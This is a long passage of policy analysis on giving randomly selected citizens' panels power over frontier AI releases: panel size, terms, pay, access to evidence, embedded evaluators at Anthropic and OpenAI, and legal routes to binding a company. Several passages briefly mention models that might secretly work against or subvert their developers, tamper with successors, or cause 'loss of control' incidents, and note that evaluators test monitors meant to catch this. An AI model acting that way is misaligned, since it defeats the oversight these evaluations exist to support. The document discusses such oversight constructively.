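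A two-thirds rule gives a lot of power to whoever decides what happens when a panel falls short of two-thirds. In South Korea, 59.5% of members voted to finish the reactors, so under such a rule the panel would have reached no decision. If a model stays on hold until two-thirds of a panel approve it, just over a third of the members can block it. If the company may release the model unless two-thirds object, a company that expects to lose the argument needs to persuade only just over a third of the members.

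These figures are only a guide, because organisers don't draw members purely at random. Quotas usually reduce the sampling error, since opinions on AI probably vary with age, education and politics. But self-selection adds a bias that a larger panel would not remove. If the public favoured release by 60 to 40 but the people who volunteered were evenly split, a random panel of 100 volunteers would lack a majority for release 54% of the time.

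Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds. When a panel's vote differs from the polls, outsiders will want to know whether the members learned something or were unusual to begin with. Organisers can find out by surveying the members before the first session with questions from a national poll.

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, study how far a panel's favourite option falls short of the best option for the whole population. They prove that the number of members needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. The number needed grows slowly with the number of options, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many members. So a panel that can release, restrict or hold a model does not need many more members than one that votes yes or no, and a panel for the whole world could be as accurate overall as one of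 the same size for a single country. The proof assumes that everyone chosen takes part and keeps the same preferences, so it has the same limits as the simpler arithmetic. A panel may also need extra members to give small groups a seat.

### How long members serve

The South Korean panel lasted 33 days and the Cambridge board about four months. A short term gives lobbyists little time to find members and win them over, but each new panel has to learn the subject from the beginning. Members of Frazier's two-year council could learn to recognise a misleading test result, but a lobbyist who befriended one of them in the second month would have 22 months to use that friendship.

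East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, divides the work between a council with long terms and panels with short ones. Its parliament voted in February 2019 to set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes how the council chooses topics and calls a temporary citizens' panel for each. A panel has 25 to 50 members, according to newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), and deliberates for several days. It drafts recommendations, which the parliament may reject, and then disbands.

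Council members serve for 18 months and meet once a month, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Chwalisz (2019) reports in *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* that eight of the 24 members are replaced every six months. The 16 who remain after each change have served for at least six months. The permanent secretary draws the new members by lot from people who have sat on an earlier panel, so they also have some experience.

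The council decides each panel's size and timetable, and later checks what the parliament and government have done. Topics can come from two council members, a party group in parliament, the government or ordinary citizens. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* adds that each panel settles the wording of its own question and chooses which experts to hear. Lobbyists have 18 months to get to know the council's members, but the recommendations are written by the panels, which meet only briefly. Lobbyists could still try to keep a topic off the agenda.

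Bürgerrat lists Paris among the cities that have adapted the East Belgian model. The permanent assembly in Paris has 100 members, which makes it closer in size to the panels people have proposed for AI. Members serve for about a year, which is long enough to follow a subject through several stages. But staggered terms would keep the panel from losing most of its knowledge, as it does if most members leave together.

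Under both models, a frontier developer would know months in advance who was going to rule on its next release. One remedy is for the secretariat to train a reserve of 300 people and draw 100 of them, under quotas, on the first day of each hold. A company that tried to win over the reserve would have to reach three times as many people, only a third of whom would sit on any one decision. Members would also lose fewer weekends. The disadvantage is that training 300 people for 40 hours each takes 12,000 person-hours instead of 4,000. Staggered 18-month terms in the reserve would limit the training load, because only 100 people would need training every six months.

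### Which public the panel represents

Most national assemblies draw on the residents or citizens of one country. East Belgium admits citizens over 16 who hold no public office. A single country has an address list or telephone system to recruit from, common institutions and, usually, few working languages. For the large American developers, the obvious choice would be the United States, because its government has the most power over them. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and people elsewhere also face the risks of a model that can break into computer networks.

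A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about four Americans and 35 people from China and India. It would have a better claim to speak for everyone a model might harm. But the US government would be reluctant to give such a panel power over American companies, and members would need interpreters for every session and translations of every document. Organisers would also struggle to recruit freely in countries whose governments punish dissent.

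In *Federated Assemblies*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) suggest building a global assembly from smaller ones, a proposal they call radical. Two city assemblies, for example, could form a parent assembly with members from both, and parent assemblies could then combine into larger ones. This would save the cost of recruiting from scratch. In the simplest case, where each person belongs to one local assembly, their algorithm gives everyone an equal chance of reaching the top assembly. It also guarantees each smaller assembly its proportional share of seats, rounded down. If national assemblies fed directly into a world assembly of 100 seats, countries with less than 1% of the population would be guaranteed no seats, and all but about 20 countries are that small. Their people would still get seats in some lotteries. People also have to sign up to the local assemblies, so the pool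 would be self-selected before the final draw.

A company could instead recruit from its own users, whom it can reach within hours in almost every country. Halpern and colleagues mention that Meta has tried very large assemblies on how to govern AI. This would be sensible for some questions, such as how a chatbot should handle private conversations, where users know best. But users gain more from a new model than other people do, and a hospital whose network an AI agent attacks may have no account with the developer. The company would also control the list and could leave people out without anyone noticing.

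Whether members come from one country or several should depend on the question. A panel deciding who within one country may use a model can reasonably represent only that country, but a panel setting the acceptable level of a risk that crosses borders has no good reason to exclude most of the people who bear it. Until a credible global panel exists, a national panel could reserve time for witnesses from other countries, or put the same question to a second panel abroad and explain any difference between their conclusions. Neither measure would give people in other countries a vote, but members would at least have to consider them.

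### Pay, leave and replacements

People who accept a seat don't always turn up. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across three American and 22 Canadian assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. The likely reasons, such as illness, a cancelled babysitter or an extra shift at work, are harder to cope with on a low income. A panel that met every quota on the day of the draw may therefore be older and better educated by the first session.

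Some organisers select an entire second panel of alternates and pay them to attend on the first day. Others invite extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then choose the set of alternates likely to best restore the panel's balance. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method improved representation and needed fewer alternates than the usual methods.

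Their method treats dropouts as independent events, which is usually reasonable among strangers. But a snowstorm or a confusing email can keep many people away at once. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) design a lottery for a larger initial panel that stays as balanced as possible even if dropouts cluster in the worst way. Organisers can choose how pessimistic to be, and the paper found that preparing for too much disruption tended to do more harm than preparing for too little. For an AI panel, hostile coverage or a company's public campaign might drive away several members at once, so some pessimism is probably justified.

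Good pay and a right to time off work would prevent some dropouts. Suppose members of a standing panel train for 40 hours and then hear four cases a year, at 35 hours each. That is 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, which is far more time off than most employers would give voluntarily. At $30 an hour, a panel of 100 would cost $540,000 a year in pay. The payments that Anthropic has committed to make within 12 months average about that much every four minutes, so saving money is a poor reason to underpay members. A flat hourly rate would attract people on low wages, who are the hardest to keep, but self-employed people with higher incomes might need compensation for lost earnings.

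Some members will leave during a long term. A standing panel can replace them from its trained reserve, using a lottery among people with traits similar to the departing member's so that nobody can choose a successor for that person's opinions. Once a hold has begun, an alternate should take over only if they have attended every session, because someone who missed the evaluators' evidence is not prepared to vote on it. If no alternate qualifies, the panel would do better to continue with 99 members.

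## What the panel must be able to see, and whether it could judge it

A panel could rule sensibly on a release only if its members saw the evidence, and today the developer holds nearly all of it. Members would need at least six kinds of evidence, and the table shows roughly who sees each kind now.

| Evidence | The public | Some evaluators or regulators | Usually only the company |
|---|---|---|---|
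| Test results, including failed runs | Verdicts and selected scores | More results, and short tests of their own | Abandoned tests, repeats, results from earlier versions |
| Incident logs | Incidents that the company or a victim discloses | Reports the law requires, files demanded in investigations | Near misses and complete logs |
| Use inside the company before release | Edited risk reports | Fuller versions of those reports | Daily records of what AI agents did |
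| Known weaknesses of the safeguards | General descriptions | Results of attempts to get around them | Unfixed flaws and working methods of attack |
| Dissent among staff | Resignations and leaks | Interviews the company permits | Internal messages and objections |
| Commercial case put to the board | Share prospectuses, press reports | Very little | Board papers and revenue forecasts |

The system cards that developers publish with each major model mostly give conclusions. In its card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that neither of two models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that staff tested capabilities at the highest reasoning setting. A panel would also want to know how many times staff ran each test and the result of each run. If a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it.

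Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model also miss much of the danger. A model could do harm inside the company long before launch, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A panel would therefore need the incident logs. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A panel that relied on lawsuits to learn of such incidents might hear of them too late to change a release decision.

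Evidence of dissent and the commercial case is the hardest to obtain. OpenAI lists what it gives outside assessors, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but the list has no board papers. Without board papers, panel members couldn't tell whether a month's delay would endanger the company or only disappoint its investors. Even OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not see everything, since Not For Private Gain is still asking what access the company gives the committee.

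### Trade secrets, share prices and dangerous details

Companies have some good reasons for keeping this evidence back. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended heavy cuts to an outside report in November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made the report harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The same detail can be both a trade secret and dangerous to share, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more to the company.

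Trade-secret law allows a company to share its secrets with a panel. A secret stays legally protected as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, and the owner can do that while sharing it with people who have promised confidentiality. The company's main worry is that someone will break that promise.

If a developer's shares trade publicly, anyone who knows that a panel is about to block a model could make money by selling the shares first. US securities law already forbids people who owe a duty of confidence from trading on important unpublished information or tipping off others. It also restricts what a listed company may tell investors privately, but exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Panel members would have to sign such an agreement and stop trading shares in developers and their main suppliers while they serve. When a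 hold begins, the company and the secretariat should announce it to everyone at once, outside trading hours.

Information hazards are the most serious obstacle, but they affect less of the evidence than the other obstacles do. In the 14-day hold described earlier, members would not need to see how people got around the safeguards to weigh how many had done so.

A confidentiality duty and closed sessions would be enough to protect most of the evidence, but the most sensitive material could easily leak from a large panel. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak would be 63% for a panel of 100 and about 10% for a group of ten. The panel could therefore draw ten members by lot to see that material. If governments required security clearance, the draw would exclude many people. The United States, for example, normally clears only its own citizens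 and can refuse those with debts or foreign ties.

The ten panel members who see the secret material are too few to represent the public, so they should not decide the case. Independent experts could write a summary for the whole panel, and the ten could confirm that it omits nothing likely to change a vote. Checking the summary is much easier than writing it, and the ten's confirmation would give the other 90 members a reason to trust it. If the ten thought the summary was misleading, they could say so without revealing the secret material.

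### Juries and grand juries that handle secrets

Courts already show trade secrets to ordinary people. Nearly every US state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which requires judges to protect an alleged secret by reasonable means. Judges may close hearings, seal records and order everyone involved in a case not to disclose the secret. In 2020, after a trial of about three months, a federal jury in Chicago decided that the radio maker Hytera had stolen secrets, including source code, from Motorola Solutions. The jury awarded $764.6 million, which the courts later reduced.

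Trial jurors have a lot of power over the verdict but almost none over the evidence. They can't demand documents or call witnesses, although some judges let them submit questions. This works tolerably well because each side's lawyers have already obtained documents from the other side and want to expose anything awkward in them. In a release hearing, the developer would argue for release, but there might be no one to argue against it. The panel would need an advocate to do that, with full access to the company's files.

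California's civil grand juries have more control over what they see. Every county must summon a grand jury at least once a year, and most juries have 19 members who serve for a year. In their civil role they investigate local government, and the state's Penal Code lets them examine public records, question officials in private, hire experts with a judge's approval, and ask a judge to summon witnesses. Any juror who deliberately reveals evidence commits a crime. The jury cannot enforce the findings and recommendations it publishes, but local authorities must reply to each one, usually within 90 days, and explain any refusal.

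Lay people can thus direct a confidential inquiry for a year and still report in public. But judges usually choose the candidates before the final lottery, and the long hours favour retired people, so a grand jury is much less representative of its county than a citizens' assembly would be. It also inspects public bodies, which have a weaker claim to secrecy than a company does. A panel would need a statute to compel a developer in the same way. Without one, it would depend on the company's consent, as outside evaluators do in 2026.

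### Embedded evaluators from September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", far more than outsiders had before (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the state, while Anthropic picks its own evaluators. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours.

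Until then, evaluators had mostly worked with much less. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September. It had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations thought the pledges should mean. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depended on their findings. They also asked companies to embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements.

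Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fall short of those conditions. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The work may still be technically careful, but a panel would have reason to ask for a second opinion.

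#### METR inside Anthropic

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A source in the story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

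Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that ordinary employees may speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

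A separate METR project shows how much a company's right to make cuts can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. McCandlish says this project began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and so would a panel that could read only the published version.

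#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

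OpenAI's terms for its assessors are more restrictive than those METR has at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and choose which employees they speak to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

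Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because employee-like access wouldn't normally require permission to talk to most colleagues.

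OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates for some of the accord's terms. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. By 3 December, METR had been inside Anthropic on its new terms for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's agreements were less than three weeks old.

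### Evaluators who report to a panel

Nothing in the published terms lets an evaluator show a citizens' panel what the company has removed from a report. A developer could add one contract clause letting evaluators present the full evidence in a closed session, either to the whole panel or to the ten members drawn for sensitive material. Most of McCandlish's objection to publication would not apply to such a session, because rival developers would not be present. Members could also ask the evaluators which cuts they considered unjustified and read the missing passages themselves.

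Evaluators that criticise a developer may fear losing their access. They would have less to fear if the panel chose them and paid them from a fund the company could not cut off, and Landemore and Tang's objection that developers engage their own evaluators would no longer apply. The panel could also set the evaluators' questions, including ones the company had not thought of or would prefer to avoid.

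Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that would suit lay members. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is testing the claim that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. For each claim, a panel could ask how good the evidence was and what would happen if the claim were false. But a developer that chooses the claims can leave out those that would be hard to defend, so the panel would need the right to add some.

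Timing is a bigger problem. METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Apollo expects to need four months. The illustrative 14-day hold gives evaluators four days of testing before the panel meets. They could finish testing in that time only if they already worked inside the company, knew its systems and had followed the model through training.

The amount of material is also a problem. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, and had so much to read that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Panel members in such a case would hear a person's summary of the agents' summaries, and should at least ask which parts a person had checked.

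### What people learn from expert evidence

Members also have to understand the evidence, even when it is complete. Hans and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested this with 480 people from a jury pool in Delaware, who watched a filmed mock trial in which experts explained mitochondrial DNA evidence. Participants understood it moderately well overall, although some made errors of definition and inference. Those with more education and more science courses did better. A panel chosen to resemble the public would therefore include members who misunderstood parts of the evaluators' findings, and organisers should check for this before the vote. A short quiz on the main facts would show which points needed explaining again.

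Studies of deliberation find that people change their minds, but it is hard to separate the effect of discussion from that of reading and reflection. In 2019, America in One Room brought 523 US voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compared them with 844 people who answered the same questions without attending. The participants' views moved closer across party lines, and their hostility towards the other party fell. The comparison group makes it unlikely that news events caused the change, but the comparison does not show whether the new opinions were better.

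*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion changed opinions on revenue sharing a lot, but made little difference to opinions on the airport, which local people had argued about for years. Members of an AI panel would probably arrive with firm views on whether AI threatens jobs but few on how to test a safeguard. Deliberation would change their views most on unfamiliar technical questions, where they also depend most on whoever briefs them.

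South Korea's reactor panel is a reason for some caution about claims that members' opinions change dramatically. The commission's first survey found 36.6% for finishing the reactors, 27.6% against and the rest undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% were in favour, almost 23 points more. But 57% of the people who had an opinion in the first survey had already been in favour, and members could not remain undecided in the final vote. Much of the apparent shift came from undecided people choosing a side.

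### How experts and organisers can steer a panel

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury of 12 people who spent four days considering the future of a track through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed mostly while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing from experts, and much less during the discussion that followed. One jury can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern is common, whoever prepares the evidence has more influence than whoever runs the discussion, and an AI company would gain more from shaping the briefing than from lobbying members afterwards.

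Discussion can undo some of this influence if members have heard different things. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) gave each person one of two articles about limits on political donations, one stressing free speech and the other the power of special interests. The articles shifted readers' opinions. The effect went away when people talked in groups that mixed readers of both articles, but not when everyone in the group had read the same one. An AI panel's organisers could copy this by having half the members hear the company first and the other half hear its critics first, then mixing them in small groups.

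Companies have convened panels about their own plans before. In the late 1990s, eight Texas electricity companies ran deliberative polls on how they should meet future demand. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose, on average, from 52% to 84%. Because the companies paid for the events, organisers had committees of consumer, environmental and business groups approve the briefing papers. Approval by critics is a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality because they will notice what a company has left out. This safeguard can fail when every group on the committee shares an assumption, for example that an AI model will eventually be released and only the date is undecided.

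Members also need access to evidence outside the briefing. The Cambridge board found its most important precaution in a study from another university. A panel with the right to call its own witnesses could do the same, but someone would have to tell members about evidence they don't know to ask for. That would give the secretariat a good deal of influence, so it matters who appoints it.

### Vaccines, modified crops and nuclear power

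Critics of binding assemblies on AI point to the public's record on other scientific questions. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) found that, in the United States, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public thought genetically modified foods were safe to eat. Scientists were also more likely to support building nuclear power plants (65% to 45%) and requiring childhood vaccination (86% to 68%). If a panel chosen to resemble the public made similar errors in its votes, it could block useful models and perhaps approve dangerous ones.

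However, the polls were of people who had not been briefed. After a month of study, the South Korean panel voted to finish two nuclear reactors. The South Australian jury rejected nuclear waste storage, but partly because members distrusted the government and doubted the economics, and physicists have no special authority on either subject.

Britain's 2003 GM Nation? debate is more awkward for advocates of panels. Many participants had chosen to take part, so the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to study genetically modified crops between two meetings. These recruits became more willing to accept that the crops might have some benefits, but also more worried about the risks. Learning more did not lead them to adopt the scientists' view. Some of their concerns, such as whether a few companies would control the food supply, were not errors about safety. But if a panel were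 asked only whether modified food is safe to eat, such concerns could lead it to the wrong answer.

Specialists should therefore answer factual questions, such as whether a vaccine causes autism or how often a model's safeguards fail, and state how sure they are. The panel should not vote on these questions. Its members should decide what level of risk is acceptable, who may be exposed to it, and what to do while the specialists remain unsure.

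Suppose a panel has decided that a public release must carry no more than a 2% chance a year of enabling an attack that shuts down a hospital. Evaluators then estimate the chance at between 1% and 4%, so the true figure could be on either side of the limit. The panel should hold the model back if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but the developer can release it if critics have to prove that it is dangerous. Expertise in computer security cannot determine who should have the burden of proof.

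Disputes like this already happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Lay members would struggle to judge which organisation had read the evidence correctly, but they could decide whether the stricter safeguards should apply when it is plausible that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic currently makes that decision.

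## Legal routes to power over a company

Anyone who wants a citizens' panel to rule on a company's releases has to decide how much power the panel should hold and which legal instrument would stop the company from taking that power back.

### The Democracy Levels scale

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale grades how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process, from 0 to 5. They modeled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Here the authority is a frontier developer and the process is a panel.

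| Level | Definition | A release panel at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: unilateral | The authority decides alone | The company releases models without asking a panel |
| 1: informing | The authority asks when it likes and interprets the answer as it likes | The company consults a panel and treats its report as advice |
| 2: specifying | The panel writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a process or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel sets release conditions, and the board can override them only by, say, a two-thirds vote |
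| 3: binding | The authority cannot veto a decision that is feasible and within the remit | The company chooses which models to submit but must obey the panel |
| 4: initiating | A condition fixed beforehand starts a binding process automatically | Every model that crosses a capability threshold goes to the panel |
| 5: metagovernance | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to use such processes | Panels can change the threshold, the timetable or the rules of the panel itself |

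A company at level 3 could avoid asking about any model it expected the panel to refuse, but at level 4 it does not have that choice. The illustrative 14-day hold is at level 4 because crossing a threshold starts it. The panel's right to choose the threshold adds an element of level 5.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, at level 4 for individual posts and level 1 for its broader policy opinions. The board was not designed to represent the public, but it is evidence that a large company will bind itself on individual cases, although restoring a post requires almost no sacrifice from Meta. AI developers have barely moved beyond level 0. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model, and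 used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say this arguably moved the company from level 0 to level 1.

The scale measures only power. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that moves up with a poorly informed or unrepresentative panel may bind itself to a bad decision. It could reduce that danger by making the panel's decisions binding only for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. They also distinguish promising to obey a panel, which a company can do in a press release, from being legally able to bind itself, which requires one of the routes below.

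| Route | Who must agree | Who can enforce it | Who can revoke it | Highest likely level for releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board promise to comply or explain | The board | Usually nobody | The board | 2 |
| Contractual approval right | The board and the other party | The other party, in court | Both parties together | 4 |
| Special shares that elect directors | The board and the stockholders | The holder of the shares | The board and the stockholders, usually with the holder's consent | 1 |
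| Attorney general's condition | The attorney general and the company | The attorney general | Both together, or a judge if it is a court order | 4 |
| Procurement condition | The government as buyer | The buying agency | The same government or its successor | As for a statute, but only for models the government buys |
| Statutory licence or power to stop | The legislature | A regulator and the courts | The legislature | 2 for a US federal panel, up to 5 in Britain |

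### A promise to comply or explain

A board can resolve at one meeting to follow a panel's decisions or publish its reasons for refusing, and can drop that promise at the next. British listed companies have followed a governance code based on the same comply-or-explain principle since the 1990s. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, found that compliance rose over time but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A panel on AI releases should therefore specify what an explanation must cover, such as which of the panel's findings the company disputes and on what evidence. The company should also have to publish the explanation before the release, while people can still object.

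OpenAI has already made a promise of this weak kind. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's company adopt the Charter in 2025. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document.

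California's frontier AI law, SB 53, can give a company's promise more force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the attorney general seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote into its framework that it would not release certain models until a panel had answered, releasing one without an answer would break the law. The company could still amend the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably deter it more than the fine.

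OpenAI favours a version of comply or explain for the federal government's own testers. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but have no power to block a release. Developers would publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, developers could release the model without penalty. The document also says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Since OpenAI does not want CAISI to have the final decision, it would presumably object even more to giving that decision to 100 citizens chosen by lottery.

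### Approval rights in a contract or certificate

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, leaves the management of a company to its board unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for most major decisions, because the agreement left the board too little to manage. Within months, the state legislature allowed companies to make such agreements with current or prospective stockholders. Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed the judgment, ruling that the challenge had come too late.

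Under the amended law, a company can agree to obtain the consent of a person or body that owns no shares, as long as the agreement is with a stockholder. A foundation that ran a panel could therefore buy one share and sign a contract under which the company would not release models above a certain threshold without the panel's consent. The legislature wrote the law with investors in mind, and this use would be new, so the first such contract might well end up in court.

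The foundation would have to enforce the contract itself. Courts often award money for a broken contract, but the foundation would lose no money if the company released a forbidden model. The contract should therefore state that a judge may order the company to hold back the release. It should also be public. *Stealth Governance* (Fisch, 2021) criticises the use of shareholder agreements to govern companies, partly because outsiders may not know what they contain. The company and the foundation could agree to cancel the contract, which would be easy if the company had chosen the foundation's directors.

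A clause in the certificate of incorporation would be harder to remove, because the board must propose an amendment and stockholders must approve it. This protects a panel best when no stockholder has a majority of the votes. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, the founders have a majority, so they could help to add a panel to the certificate and help to remove it a year later. A company might also escape the clause by merging with another company or by moving its legal home, as SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the drafters would need to cover both.

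### Shares that elect directors

A special class of shares could let a panel elect some of the directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Strine (2015), then chief justice of Delaware, gives the best argument for this in *The Dangers of Denial*. He argues that directors will put stockholders first as long as only stockholders can elect and sue them, and that people who want companies to protect others should give those others enforceable rights.

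Delaware law gives the holders of a special class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm their rights. But a merger can eliminate those rights unless the certificate expressly covers mergers, and a company's founding documents can let stockholders override that class's holders, as Anthropic's do.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement behind the Trust. The Forum does not list the members of the public whom the Trust is supposed to benefit among the enforcers. They also can't sue Anthropic for neglecting its public mission, because Delaware allows those lawsuits only from stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. The documents for a panel's shares could name outside organisations as additional enforcers.

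Directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, whoever elected them, and must use their own judgement. So a panel that elected most of the board would, like Anthropic's trustees, have only indirect influence over a release. The panel could only advise on a particular model, but it could make sure its advice arrived before the decision. Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of certain major board actions and can request information from the company, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. A panel could negotiate similar rights and include release decisions among the actions that require notice.

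### Assemblies of shareholders

Landemore and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have proposed assemblies of randomly selected shareholders. The idea builds on *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), in which Hart and Zingales argue that shareholders care about more than money. Someone who owns part of a factory and lives beside it may accept a lower profit for cleaner air. The board cannot learn this from the company's share price. Most small investors lack the time to study such questions and have little reason to, since one vote rarely changes the result. An assembly could find out what shareholders would want if they studied such questions.

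Such an assembly might be more cautious about AI than a developer's executives. Many people who own shares in Alphabet through a pension fund also own shares in banks, hospitals and power companies that an AI agent could attack. They might give up some of Alphabet's profit to protect the rest of their savings.

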